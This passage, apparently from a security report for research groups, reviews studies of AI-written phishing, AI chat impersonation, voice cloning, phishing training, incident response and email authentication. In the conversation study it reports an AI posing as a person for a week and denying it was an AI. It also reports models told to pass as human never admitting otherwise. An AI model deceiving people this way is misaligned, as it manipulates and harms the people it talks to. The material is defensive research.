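### Which details convince, and which raise suspicion

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States to find out which details make a false message believable. Participants gave their name, workplace, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a short description of a project the two shared. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. They gave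 1,436 usable ratings.

| What the AI knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More detail helped modestly. Only the most detailed level clearly raised willingness to open the link compared with the least detailed, with odds about 2.3 times as high.

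In 300 emails, the AI posed as another person who mentioned the coworker, much as a stranger might write to Duarte that Martin Keogh had suggested getting in touch. Participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of these emails, compared with 35.1% of emails from a named person who did not mention the coworker and 31.0% of those from a department. The AI did not pose as the coworker in any of the emails.

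Francia and colleagues warn against reading this as the effect of the coworker's name, because all 300 emails came from the level that also included the shared project. Within that level, their published figures show that participants would have opened the link in 142 of the 300 emails (47%), but in only 12 of the other 58 (21%). All 358 emails drew on the same kinds of information, so the form of the approach seems to matter as well as the amount of detail. However, the AI chose the form, and Francia and colleagues sorted the emails afterwards, so other differences between the emails could explain the gap.

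Personal details could also make an email suspicious. Of participants' 329 comments about these details, 109 counted against the message, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person rejected an email about lesson plans because they didn't write any, and another received an email mentioning an events team that their employer didn't have. Comments on how the request arrived were more consistently negative (58 of 62), often because a real request would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams.

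A group's publications show who works together and on what, but not habits such as always exchanging data through one shared folder or settling urgent matters by phone. An outsider's AI has to guess at these habits. Members therefore have more chances to notice a wrong guess when the group has settled routines than when every request arrives differently.

Detail also changed what people did with emails they would not open. The share who would report the message fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave the same way at work, colleagues are least likely to hear about the best-tailored emails.

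None of these percentages predicts what would happen in a real inbox. The participants knew every email was fake, saw no genuine ones for comparison and had no live links to click. They had also provided accurate information, which an attacker would have to find and would sometimes get wrong. The survey is more useful for comparing the emails with each other.

### A week of conversation

The false admirers in the Berkeley Lab case spent weeks or months gaining a scientist's trust, which takes far more work than sending a single email. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could do that work. They study pig butchering, a fraud they call romance-baiting because they find the usual name dehumanising, but the conversations in their experiment stayed platonic.

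Volunteers, mainly from a university community, agreed to exchange WhatsApp messages with two people for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Only one of them was a person, who had six hours of training. The other was an AI program built on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both followed plans drawn from scammers' playbooks, and on the last day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 32 volunteers who began, 22 finished.

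Ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) did as the AI asked, and four (18%) did as the human asked. The volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages and rated it higher on an overall measure of trust. The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust. For reliability, which probably matters more when a scientist decides whether to share data, its lead was small enough to be chance.

The AI forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but people accepted its excuse that it was forgetful that day. Some participants asked their partner whether it was an AI and believed the denial. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all instructed to pass as human, whether they were AIs, and none ever admitted it. So asking a suspicious correspondent doesn't establish that they are human. When the participants learned that one of their partners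 had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one, which Gressel and colleagues attribute mostly to hindsight.

The comparison between the AI and human partners is less reliable than the headline figures suggest. Six people account for the whole difference in compliance. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's. The human partners were amateurs, while real scammers have months of practice. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas a scientist who receives odd messages can stop answering. The experiment is stronger evidence that an AI can pass as a person for a week of casual conversation, at least with people who have no reason to suspect it.

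Criminals were already using AI for part of this work. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said the main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked workers still cost less than AI. That obstacle weakens as models become cheaper, and it doesn't apply to groups without a captive workforce.

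### A copied voice

Duarte might try to settle her doubts about an email by listening to the caller's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices and played short clips to 604 listeners.

In one part of the study, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical listener said yes every time. When one was a clone of that person's voice, the typical listener still said yes 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. The clones were therefore much more convincing than a natural soundalike.

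Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would have given 50%. They therefore mistook about one real voice in three for a fake. Someone who screened calls by ear would accept many impostors and also turn away real colleagues. These listeners knew that some of the voices were artificial, but a researcher answering the phone would not have that warning. Longer clips were easier to judge correctly, and most of the clips were short, averaging about five seconds.

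Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found something similar when 50 listeners compared 40 human voices with clones of them. The clones sounded as real as the human voices, but not more so. The researchers had looked for this stronger effect because earlier experiments had found that AI-generated faces can seem more real than human ones. Their recordings were single sentences without breaths or hesitations, which may have removed some of the clues that separate people from machines.

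All the listeners in both studies heard strangers. Duarte has talked to Keogh for two years and might notice that his jokes or his pauses were missing, so a clone of his voice would be less likely to fool her. The results apply more directly to a collaborator she has met once at a conference. Neither study included a conversation. A caller has to answer questions, which gives the recipient more evidence to judge than a voice reading a sentence, but a caller can also hurry her or blame a bad connection.

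### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments had an AI agent pose as a colleague the participant already knew, write to them for weeks and then ask for code, data or money. Lin used real professors' names, but sent one email and asked the students only to read a paper. Gressel and colleagues ran long conversations, but between strangers, and asked for a trivial favour. We cannot estimate how well the full attack would work by simply multiplying these results together, because they come from different people doing different things.

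It is not clear whether the combination would raise or lower the numbers. Lin's replies suggest that a known name makes people less guarded. But a real working relationship gives the recipient shared history against which to check the impostor, and wrong details were a common reason for disbelief in Francia and colleagues' survey. An impostor who had read Keogh's mailbox would know that history too.

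The gap is partly due to ethical constraints. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field test would have meant sending deceptive messages about real coworkers into real workplaces. But in Lin's study, the professors agreed to the use of their names and an ethics board approved the deception. With the same arrangement, an experimenter could ask for a decoy file instead of a click, and count how many people sent it and how many first checked with the real professor.

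## Who is fooled, and what training and reporting change

Many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails, and some have let researchers analyse the results. Employers test the same people repeatedly, so the results can show whether certain people keep clicking and whether training stops them. The tests reveal less about impersonation, because they mostly count clicks on links in mass emails, and hardly any of the emails appeared to come from a colleague the recipient knew.

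### The people who keep clicking

Between June 2016 and February 2020, a large research university sent 17 test email campaigns to its faculty and staff. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 19,341 people. The click rate was 12.47%, and recipients reported 5.62% of the emails as suspicious.

People who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Clicking may be habit-forming, or some people may be consistently more likely to click, perhaps because of their jobs. If clicking is a habit, preventing one click also prevents later ones, but people with a stable tendency to click need lasting protection, such as a login that a fake page can't capture.

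A stable tendency alone could produce figures like these. In a hypothetical university where nobody's tendency changes, three-quarters of the staff click on 6% of tests and the other quarter click on 30%, for an average of 12%. Anyone who clicked on the last test probably belongs to the click-prone quarter, so people who clicked last time click on the next test 21% of the time, compared with 11% for those who did not. That is close to the real pattern, although no click in this example affects a later one.

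Hydari and colleagues estimate how much a click itself changes later behavior. They adjust for each person's stable tendency to click, using facts such as whether the person clicked on their first test, how many tests they received and where they work. They also adjust for earlier clicks and reports, which influence both the present click and the next one. To do this, they give more weight to people who behaved unexpectedly given their record, so that clickers and non-clickers have comparable pasts.

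Without correction, a click on one test appears to raise the chance of clicking on the next by 11.6 percentage points. Correcting only for people's stable tendency to click reduces this to 1.4 points, and making both corrections gives 7.1. Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the limits between which the true effect probably lies, and conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable tendency. The lower limit supports this conclusion because it is 88% below the uncorrected figure. The upper limit is only 39% below that figure, so clicking may well have a substantial effect of its own.

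Everyone who clicked saw a training page straight away, so these figures combine the effects of clicking and training. Even the lower limit suggests that the two together made people slightly more likely to click next time.

A simpler method, which compares each person only with themselves, gives the opposite answer, that a click seems to make the next one 8.8 points less likely. This apparent drop comes from the arithmetic. If someone clicks on two emails out of ten, leaving out one they clicked leaves one click among the other nine, while leaving out one they didn't click leaves two. A security office that used this method would credit its training with an improvement that never happened.

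### What makes someone click

How often people click on a phishing email depends heavily on its lure, the story it tells to attract the click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten test emails at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre that belongs to a large research university. Staff clicked on 1.8% of the emails about a suspended Outlook account, 7.6% of those about enrolling for benefits and 30.8% of those about a change to the vacation policy, even though the last two subjects are similar.

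A lure that fits the recipient's current work seems to do especially well. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports on a year of tests at 20 European companies. The most successful email told recipients that somebody had mentioned them in Jira, a task-tracking program. It fooled 36% of them, although it went to only about 90 people. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports that at another company, the most successful of three emails was about renewing access badges, sent while staff were returning to the office after a pandemic lockdown. For Duarte, the equivalent might be a comment on a shared manuscript in the week before its deadline.

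The evidence that appeals to authority make phishing more effective is more mixed than security advice usually suggests. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants were worst at recognising phishing emails that appealed to authority. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) also reports that authority and urgency made people more susceptible. But Tóth and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between either cue and failing a phishing test, using more than 13,000 test emails. In *Phish Out of Water* (2026), Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues report preliminary survey results from a test of over 50,000 Walmart employees, which suggest no difference in clicking between five types of cue.

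These studies mostly tested emails that sounded official, not messages that seemed to come from the recipient's own supervisor. Lin's students and the university staff in Bethany and colleagues' experiment responded readily to a supervisor's name. Tóth and colleagues' clearest associations were also with trust. Emails that appealed to helpfulness, appeared to come from inside the company or used personal details fooled more people. Each association was weak, with a correlation of 0.07 or less, where 1 is perfect. Still, someone posing as Keogh to ask Duarte for a favour would combine all three.

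Workload has better support. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, associates mental fatigue and decision fatigue with clicking on phishing links. Lain, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of three tests. Several blamed the number of emails they had to handle, and one said that visiting any link in a message was "just my way of working". The interviewees also knew the usual warning signs. *MORPHEUS* lists lack of knowledge as a risk factor, which may well be true for a student who has never heard of phishing, but when experienced staff fail, it seems to be more often because they aren't looking for the signs.

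Age is a poor predictor of who falls for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a trial at a large company, found that employees aged 18 and 19 clicked most, and that those in their fifties did worse than those in their twenties or over 60. In the Pakistani study, people over 25 were more susceptible than younger people. The company trial found no effect of gender after accounting for type of job. Employees who used a single specialised program all day were more at risk than those who rarely used a computer, so time spent at a screen does not by itself teach people to recognise phishing. Confidence may also be a poor predictor, since one interviewee had failed two tests but was sure of never having received a phishing email at work.

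A group can't protect itself by identifying its gullible members and watching them. In San Diego, 9.7% of staff failed a phishing test in the first month, but 56% had failed at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven test emails and clicked on the eighth. In the trial by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 32% of employees clicked on at least one of eight emails over 15 months.

### A trial of training at a medical centre

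The San Diego trial tested the usual form of training, in which anyone who clicks on a test email lands on a page about phishing. The medical centre assigned 19,789 employees at random to five groups and sent each person one test email a month for eight months in 2023. When people in the control group clicked, they saw an ordinary error page with no mention of phishing. The other four groups saw one of these:

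- a page of general advice
- an interactive exercise with questions
- the page of advice, rewritten around the email that had just fooled them
- the interactive exercise, rewritten in the same way

Trained staff clicked on lures 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is statistically reliable, but small compared with the gap between a weak lure and a strong one. Training cut clicks on an email about a compromised login from 3.4% to about 1%, but every group, including the control group, clicked on an email about vacation policy about 30% of the time.

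The medical centre also required everyone to complete a general security course once a year. Ho, Mirian and colleagues reasoned that if the course worked, people who had taken it recently should click less than people who had taken it long ago. They found no significant relationship, and employees who had finished the course within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue.

For a research group of 20, the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of clicking on a certain email and they decide independently. The chance that at least one person clicks is:

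1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 88%

If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 points, to 8.3%, the result is:

1 − 0.917²⁰ ≈ 82%

An attacker who needs only one member's login would hardly notice the difference.

People learned so little partly because most never saw the training. Only about 10% of recipients failed a typical test, and everybody else got no lesson, though many of them would click on a later email. Among those who did see the training, over half of sessions ended within ten seconds, and depending on the format, between 37% and 51% lasted zero seconds (browsers that block scripts may account for some of these). People completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had seen the training before completed it as often as newcomers, so boredom from repetition doesn't explain the low completion rate.

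People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who left one unfinished. They may have learned from the exercise, or they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho, Mirian and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who completed the static pages had no such advantage, and those who completed several had higher odds of failing. But only people who had failed several times could complete several sessions, so their higher odds may mainly reflect a habit of clicking.

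### Why other studies disagree

The trial by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun gave a worse result. A company in logistics, finance and other services sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020. Half of those who failed went to a training page designed by a specialist firm. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times. For more dangerous actions, such as entering a password, the figures were 2,730 and 2,155.

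A questionnaire at the end of the trial suggested an explanation. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is a hypothesis.

The later study by Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of a reminder. Over six weeks in 2021, a company sent three test emails to 4,554 employees. Some who failed saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received no feedback. Among people who had failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group went on to fail all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and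 1.5% of those who got only the warning email. The training and warning groups did not differ significantly.

Lain, Jost and colleagues conclude that training works by reminding people that phishing exists, and that its content adds nothing measurable. The interviews support this, as almost none of the interviewees had read the page and many valued the reminder. However, the 7.9% amounts to only about ten people and the 0.7% to one, and six weeks is too short to show how quickly a reminder fades. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no further benefit.

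Tóth and colleagues are much more optimistic. They followed more than 1,300 employees of one European holding company through 2024. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last three months. They attribute the drop to the training and report that employees who completed the course were 70% less likely to fail again.

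The study had no untrained group, so it can't show what would have happened without the course. The company used 31 different emails, whose failure rates ran from zero to 36%, and the San Diego results show how much changing the lure can move the average. The August low came when many staff were on holiday. The staff also knew the programme included tests, and after a few months they probably expected one.

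The 70% figure has the same weakness. About 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, but most people don't fail twice anyway. In the control group of the study by Lain, Jost and colleagues, at least two-thirds of those who failed once did not fail again, even though they never learned that they had failed. The comparison is rough because they received only three emails each and so had fewer chances to fail again, but it is enough to show that the course can't account for the whole 70%.

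| Study | Staff and duration | Untrained comparison group | Result for trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun | 14,733 over 15 months | Yes | 16% more clicks than untrained staff |
| Lain, Jost and colleagues | 4,554 over six weeks | Yes | Fewer repeat failures, but a warning email did as well |
| Ho, Mirian and colleagues | 19,789 over eight months | Yes | Clicked 1.7 points less often |
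| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 over nearly four years | No | Clicked 1.4 to 7.1 points more often after a failure and its training page |
| Tóth and colleagues | About 1,300 over 12 months | No | Failure rate roughly halved |

The studies with an untrained group deserve more weight, and the long trials among them found either a small benefit or some harm. Ho, Mirian and colleagues cite an earlier randomised experiment by Caputo and colleagues that found no significant difference after three rounds of tests. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, also found training ineffective in a large-scale repeat of this kind of test.

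Tóth and colleagues' course may still have reduced clicking. It was compulsory for everyone who failed, unlike the training in the two long trials, and the evidence against compulsory training comes from a few dozen people who had failed twice. But even if training caused the whole fall from 8.5% to 4.2%, the chance that someone in a group of 20 clicked would still be 58%, down from 83%.

The design of a training page may also matter. In Hydari and colleagues' data, a click raised the chance of another by about 6 percentage points when the page had no special features, and by almost nothing when the page explained the emotional trick and urged people to report such messages. However, the university did not assign these features at random, and the comparison uses only 17 campaigns, so the pages may have differed in other ways. A click also raised the chance of another the most, by about 11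 points, when the next email used the same persuasive cues, and by only 4 points when it shared none.

For a research group, this favours short, frequent reminders over an afternoon course. A two-minute account of a real attempt at the start of a monthly meeting also reaches people who have never failed a test. Lain, Jost and colleagues also suggest announced drills, in which an email says it is a test and asks people to practise reporting it. Nobody has measured whether either would help against a false collaborator. The 2021 trial was going to include an email imitating fraud by a false chief executive, which would have been closer to this threat than its other emails, but the company cancelled it because it was confusing staff.

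Warnings did much better than training. In the same 2021 trial, one-third of employees saw a short warning above each test email, another third saw a warning that listed the reasons for suspicion, and the rest saw none. The short-warning group clicked 1,427 times, the detailed-warning group 1,289 times and the group without warnings 3,964 times, so either warning cut clicks by about two-thirds. The longer text added no significant benefit. But the company put these warnings only on the test emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Outside a trial, a warning appears only if a filter detects a suspicious email, which the one at TU Braunschweig almost never did.

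### What reports can catch

The calculation for 20 people assumes that nobody warns anybody else. If the first person to notice something odd tells the rest, one cautious member can protect the whole group.

In the 2021 trial, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. About 21,000 employees had the button, including some outside the trial, and they reported 18,476 emails over 15 months. The rate of reports held steady throughout. In the last five months, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the company traced these to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

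Speed matters as much as the number of reports. About 10% of the reports on test emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people in a company of 1,000, 8 to 25 of them would report the email, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

Slower warnings help far fewer people. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) describes a test at a US university in which students received an email that falsely claimed to come from a campus organisation. The real organisation posted warnings a few hours later, but by then the vast majority of students had already fallen for the email.

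A group of 20 can't expect a suspicious email to be reported as quickly as it would be in a large company. Participants in the 2021 trial reported about 9% of the test emails they received. At that rate, if all 20 members received the same message, there would be an 86% chance that at least one reported it, but only about an even chance of a report within half an hour. The chance of at least one report would be 69% at the 5.62% reporting rate in Hydari and colleagues' university study, and 97% at Walmart's 16.81%.

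These calculations apply to an attacker who writes to everybody. If an impostor writes only to Duarte, the message will be reported only if she becomes suspicious. Francia and colleagues' survey suggests that the better a message fits people, the less likely they are to report it. A group therefore needs a rule that applies to certain requests even when nobody is suspicious, such as always confirming a new bank account by phone.

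Reports are still useful against attacks aimed at one person at a time, because they bring separate messages together. If two recipients of Song Wu's alleged requests had posted them in the same place, they might have wondered why one professor needed the same program twice. University reporting buttons don't do this for a collaboration, because Duarte's reports go to her IT desk and Keogh's colleagues report to theirs. A channel shared by every partner would collect the reports in one place, provided members know about it before they need it. *MORPHEUS* notes that uncertainty about how to report an email can make employees more susceptible.

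Reports also take less work to handle than security offices tend to fear. In the 2021 trial, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. About half were harmless and a third were spam, but software sorted most of them, and the company's IT staff had to judge only about 1.5 per day. Research groups don't have such software, but they will also get far fewer reports, and handling one false alarm a month is worthwhile if it means hearing about a real attempt.

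Rewards don't seem to increase reporting. Lain, Jost and colleagues promised some employees a box of chocolates for each phishing email they correctly reported, and found no significant difference. Several interviewees regarded reporting as part of their job.

### The first hour after a report

No study has tested what a research group should do in the first hour, so the steps below are based on the cases and on what attackers did with accounts they had taken over. The steps assume that the group has named one person to receive reports and a deputy.

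1. **Find out what happened.** The reporter may have only read the message, or may have replied, clicked, typed a password, opened a file or sent something. The company in the 2021 trial built a version of this question into its button, with a box to tick for anyone who had opened the link or attachment. Of the people who entered a password or took another dangerous step and were not told that it was a test, only 6% reported the email at once. Whoever takes the report should thank the person and leave blame out of it, because a colleague who expects a scolding may say nothing.

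2. **Keep the original message.** A screenshot shows only what the sender wanted people to see. The full message contains technical headers that record its route, and investigators need them. Springer, Senkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities*, used headers from 24 emails to work out that the attackers had sent them through taken-over university accounts. Nobody should reply to the sender in the meantime, even to accuse him.

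3. **Warn the group.** The warning should give the sender's address, the name he used, his story and what he asked for, without a working link. It should ask whether anyone else has heard from him, including weeks ago. If the attacker may be inside someone's mailbox, the warning should go by phone or chat, since he could read an email about himself and delete it before its owner sees it.

4. **Close the account if anyone typed a password.** The university's IT desk should change the password, end every open session and check for mail rules or login methods that the owner did not set up. Changing the password alone may not be enough, because a relayed sign-in page gives the attacker a session that is already open. The desk should also check remote access to the university's network. The attackers in the German case logged in to one university's network, used it to reach a mail account at a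 second and then wrote to people at a third.

5. **Try to recover what has gone.** If someone has sent money, the finance office should call the bank at once, while the payment may still be reversible. If someone has sent data or code, the group should tell the data protection office and whoever supplied the material. For restricted software, it should also tell the export control office.

6. **Tell the person whose name the attacker used.** Keogh can warn people whom Duarte has never met, and he may already have heard from others. The group should reach him on a number it had before the message arrived. It should also report the false account to the mail provider, and to the security office at his university, since a single report of this kind started the investigation of Song.

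7. **Warn the partner institutions.** Springer and colleagues traced tailored phishing pages aimed at 93 universities, 58 of them in Germany. They suggest that the attackers sent mail from one university to another to exploit the trust between them. A partner that learns of a hijacked account can treat its messages with suspicion until the owner has it back.

The group should check a compromised account again that night. In the German case, the attackers sent phishing emails during the day but usually waited until after 10 p.m. to send bulk spam, with up to 1,000 recipients per message, possibly because IT staff had gone home.

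Anyone who reports a suspicious email should hear what it turned out to be, even if it was genuine. In the 2021 trial by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, employees who were told they had caught a malicious email went on to report more than others did. Part of that difference comes from selection, since only people who had already caught one could be told so. But a reply takes a minute to write, and a colleague who never gets one has little reason to report the next odd message.

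## Securing accounts and email domains

Ho and colleagues found that training leaves most people about as likely to click a phishing link as before, so a research group needs defences that still work after someone has been fooled. Email authentication helps a mail server recognise a forged sender address. Phishing-resistant sign-in stops an attacker from using a password typed into a fake page. Neither stops email from a lookalike address, which most known impostors in research used, although some warning labels can draw attention to one.

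### How a mail server checks the sender

If a message from m.keogh@northlab.example reaches Duarte's university, the receiving server can run three checks using records that the owner of northlab.example publishes in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domains.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks which machine sent the message. The server takes the domain from the return address, which is separate from the From field, and looks up the list of machines that may send mail for that domain. The message passes if the sending machine is on the list.
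2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. Keogh's mail server signs each message with a secret key and names the domain it signs for. The receiving server finds the matching public key in that domain's records, and uses it to verify that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) compares these results with the From field. The message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeded for the domain that Duarte sees. If it fails, the server looks up the owner's policy. "None" requests no action, "quarantine" means that the message is suspicious and usually belongs in the spam folder, and "reject" means that the server should refuse it.

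SPF and DKIM alone can't expose a forgery, because an attacker can pass both using their own domain. Comparing that domain with the one in the From field reveals the mismatch.

| Message in Keogh's name | SPF and DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by Keogh | Pass for northlab.example | Pass |
| Forged sender address | Fail, or pass for the attacker's own domain | Fail |
| Lookalike address at north-lab.example | Pass for north-lab.example | Pass |
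| Account takeover | Pass for northlab.example | Pass |

The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), states that DMARC does not address similar-looking domains or false display names. DMARC also validates only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign. A pass means Keogh's university authorised the message, but the writer could still be an intruder or somebody misusing a university alias.

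Blocking forged addresses is still worthwhile, because they are the hardest for the recipient to spot. An attacker who can't use Keogh's exact address has to use a similar one, which Duarte has some chance of noticing.

### How North Korean hackers used weak settings

The FBI's *North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (2024), an advisory issued with the State Department and the National Security Agency, describes Kimsuky, a group within North Korea's military intelligence service. Its members posed as academics, journalists and think tank staff to learn what foreign experts and officials thought about North Korea.

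One email invited its recipient to give a keynote at a think tank's private workshop for a $500 fee. The attackers had apparently got into a university's mail system and sent it from there. SPF and DKIM both passed because the message did come from the university. DMARC failed because the From field showed the think tank's domain. But the think tank had set its DMARC policy to "none", so the invitation went to the recipient's inbox.

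In November 2023, the attackers posed as a real journalist who wanted an interview. The journalist's news outlet had no DMARC policy. A postscript said the journalist's work account would soon be blocked for a while and asked the recipient to use a personal account instead. This gave the recipient a reason not to reply to the forged address, since replies there would normally go to the real journalist. The attackers had also set a different reply address in both emails, so if a sceptical recipient had replied to ask whether the message was genuine, the reply would have gone to the attackers.

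The FBI recommends that domain owners, in these cases the think tank and the news outlet, set their policy to "quarantine" or "reject".

### How many universities enforce DMARC

A domain enforces DMARC if its policy is "quarantine" or "reject". Valimail's *2026 State of DMARC Report* (2026) covers domains ending in .edu, which mostly belong to US colleges and universities. Palisade's *Canadian postsecondary email-authentication benchmark 2026* (2026) covers 247 Canadian institutions. For comparison, Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* covers popular web domains of all kinds in August 2026.

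| Domains | Have a DMARC record | Enforce it, as a share of all domains |
|---|---|---|
| .edu domains (Valimail) | 78% | 33% |
| Canadian colleges and universities (Palisade) | 93% | 57% |
| Popular web domains (Chenard) | 58% | 37% |

Valimail and Palisade, which Chenard runs, both sell email authentication services, so they benefit if the gap looks large. But the counts come from public records, and Palisade publishes its numerators and denominators. Palisade looked up each institution's website domain, which may not be the one that staff use for email. THE Journal's *DMARC Study of Education Domains Warns of Widespread Vulnerabilities* (2023) reported an older count, in which only 401 of 12,050 .edu domains (3%) had reached "reject". That count leaves out domains set to "quarantine", so the rise to 33% is partly due to a change in what was counted.

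Collaborations are more exposed than single institutions, since an attacker can choose which partner to imitate. If five institutions work together and each has a 57% chance of enforcing DMARC, the chance that all five do is:

0.57⁵ ≈ 6%

At Valimail's 33%, it is about 0.4%. A group can check its domain's policy in a few minutes because the policy is public. Keogh's university would publish its policy as a line of text at _dmarc.northlab.example. If that line contains "p=none", forged mail in his name may get through.

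Universities are slow to enforce DMARC partly because many systems send mail in their name, such as a payroll supplier, a newsletter service or a forgotten departmental server. If one of these doesn't authenticate properly, enforcement sends its genuine mail to spam. Herr and Levine advise domain owners to start with a policy of "none" and collect the daily reports that receiving servers provide, which can take many months. Of the 229 Canadian institutions with a DMARC record, 31 had given no address for these reports, so they weren't collecting the evidence they would need to move to enforcement.

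A deadline seems to increase DMARC adoption. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a 2017 directive required US federal agencies to adopt DMARC and move to a "reject" policy, and adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. Universities are less centralised, and nobody can impose the same requirement on all of them at once.

Mailing lists also cause particular difficulty for research. A list resends each message from its own server, so SPF no longer succeeds for the author's domain. If the list adds a footer, it usually breaks the DKIM signature too, and genuine posts then fail DMARC. Herr and Levine say that domains whose users might post to lists should not publish "reject", while the US government's general security goals recommend "reject". For a university, "quarantine" is a sensible compromise, which the FBI's advisory also accepts. The university should monitor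 for at least a month before adopting it.

Mailing lists have mostly adapted by replacing the author's address with one of their own. This solves the delivery problem, but it also gets subscribers used to seeing a colleague's name next to an unfamiliar address.

By default, DMARC accepts a pass from any subdomain of the same organisation, so a weak SPF record on one department's subdomain can let an outsider send mail as the university, even under an enforced policy. In *Weak Subdomain SPF Lets 79,000 Domains Be Spoofed Past DMARC*, Touil (2026) reports a study that found this weakness in 79,000 families of domains. A domain owner can require an exact match for SPF instead, provided that all its genuine mail either matches or carries a valid DKIM signature.

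### Why one-time codes fail and passkeys don't

A relayed sign-in page, such as TA419's, forwards the victim's password and one-time code to the real service within seconds. Because the attacker's machine made the connection, the service sends it the session token, a long string that keeps a browser logged in.

The code fails because it only shows that the person has the right phone, and it works no matter which page they type it into. Apps where the user taps "approve" have the same weakness, because the victim is trying to log in and expects the request.

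Passkeys and security keys tie the login to the genuine site. A passkey is a credential stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager, and a security key is a small separate device that does the same job.

1. When Duarte registers, her device creates a pair of keys for that site's domain. The service stores the public key, and the private key stays with her.
2. When she logs in, the service sends a new random number. Her browser passes it to the device, along with the domain of the page that is actually open.
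3. The device looks for a key that belongs to that domain. If it finds one, and Duarte unlocks it, it signs the number and the domain together.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

On a relayed page, the attacker can forward the genuine random number, but the page has the wrong domain, so Duarte's device has no key for it and signs nothing. She also has no code to type in by mistake. The false browser window that TA419 drew inside its page could show any address, but the real browser would still have used the domain of the page underneath. This protection works equally well for people who are completely deceived, which training cannot achieve.

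The best-known early evidence for security keys comes from Google, which told the security journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. This was Google's own claim, and it had no comparison group. A 2022 attack on the internet company Cloudflare came closer to a real test. The attackers texted at least 76 employees a link to a fake login page. Three typed in their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because the accounts required security keys. A very similar attack at about the same time breached the communications company Twilio.

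Both companies could issue keys to every employee and refuse all other methods. A university has visitors, part-time students and people who log in from their own phones, so it will probably cover fewer accounts and gain less.

### The university payroll thefts

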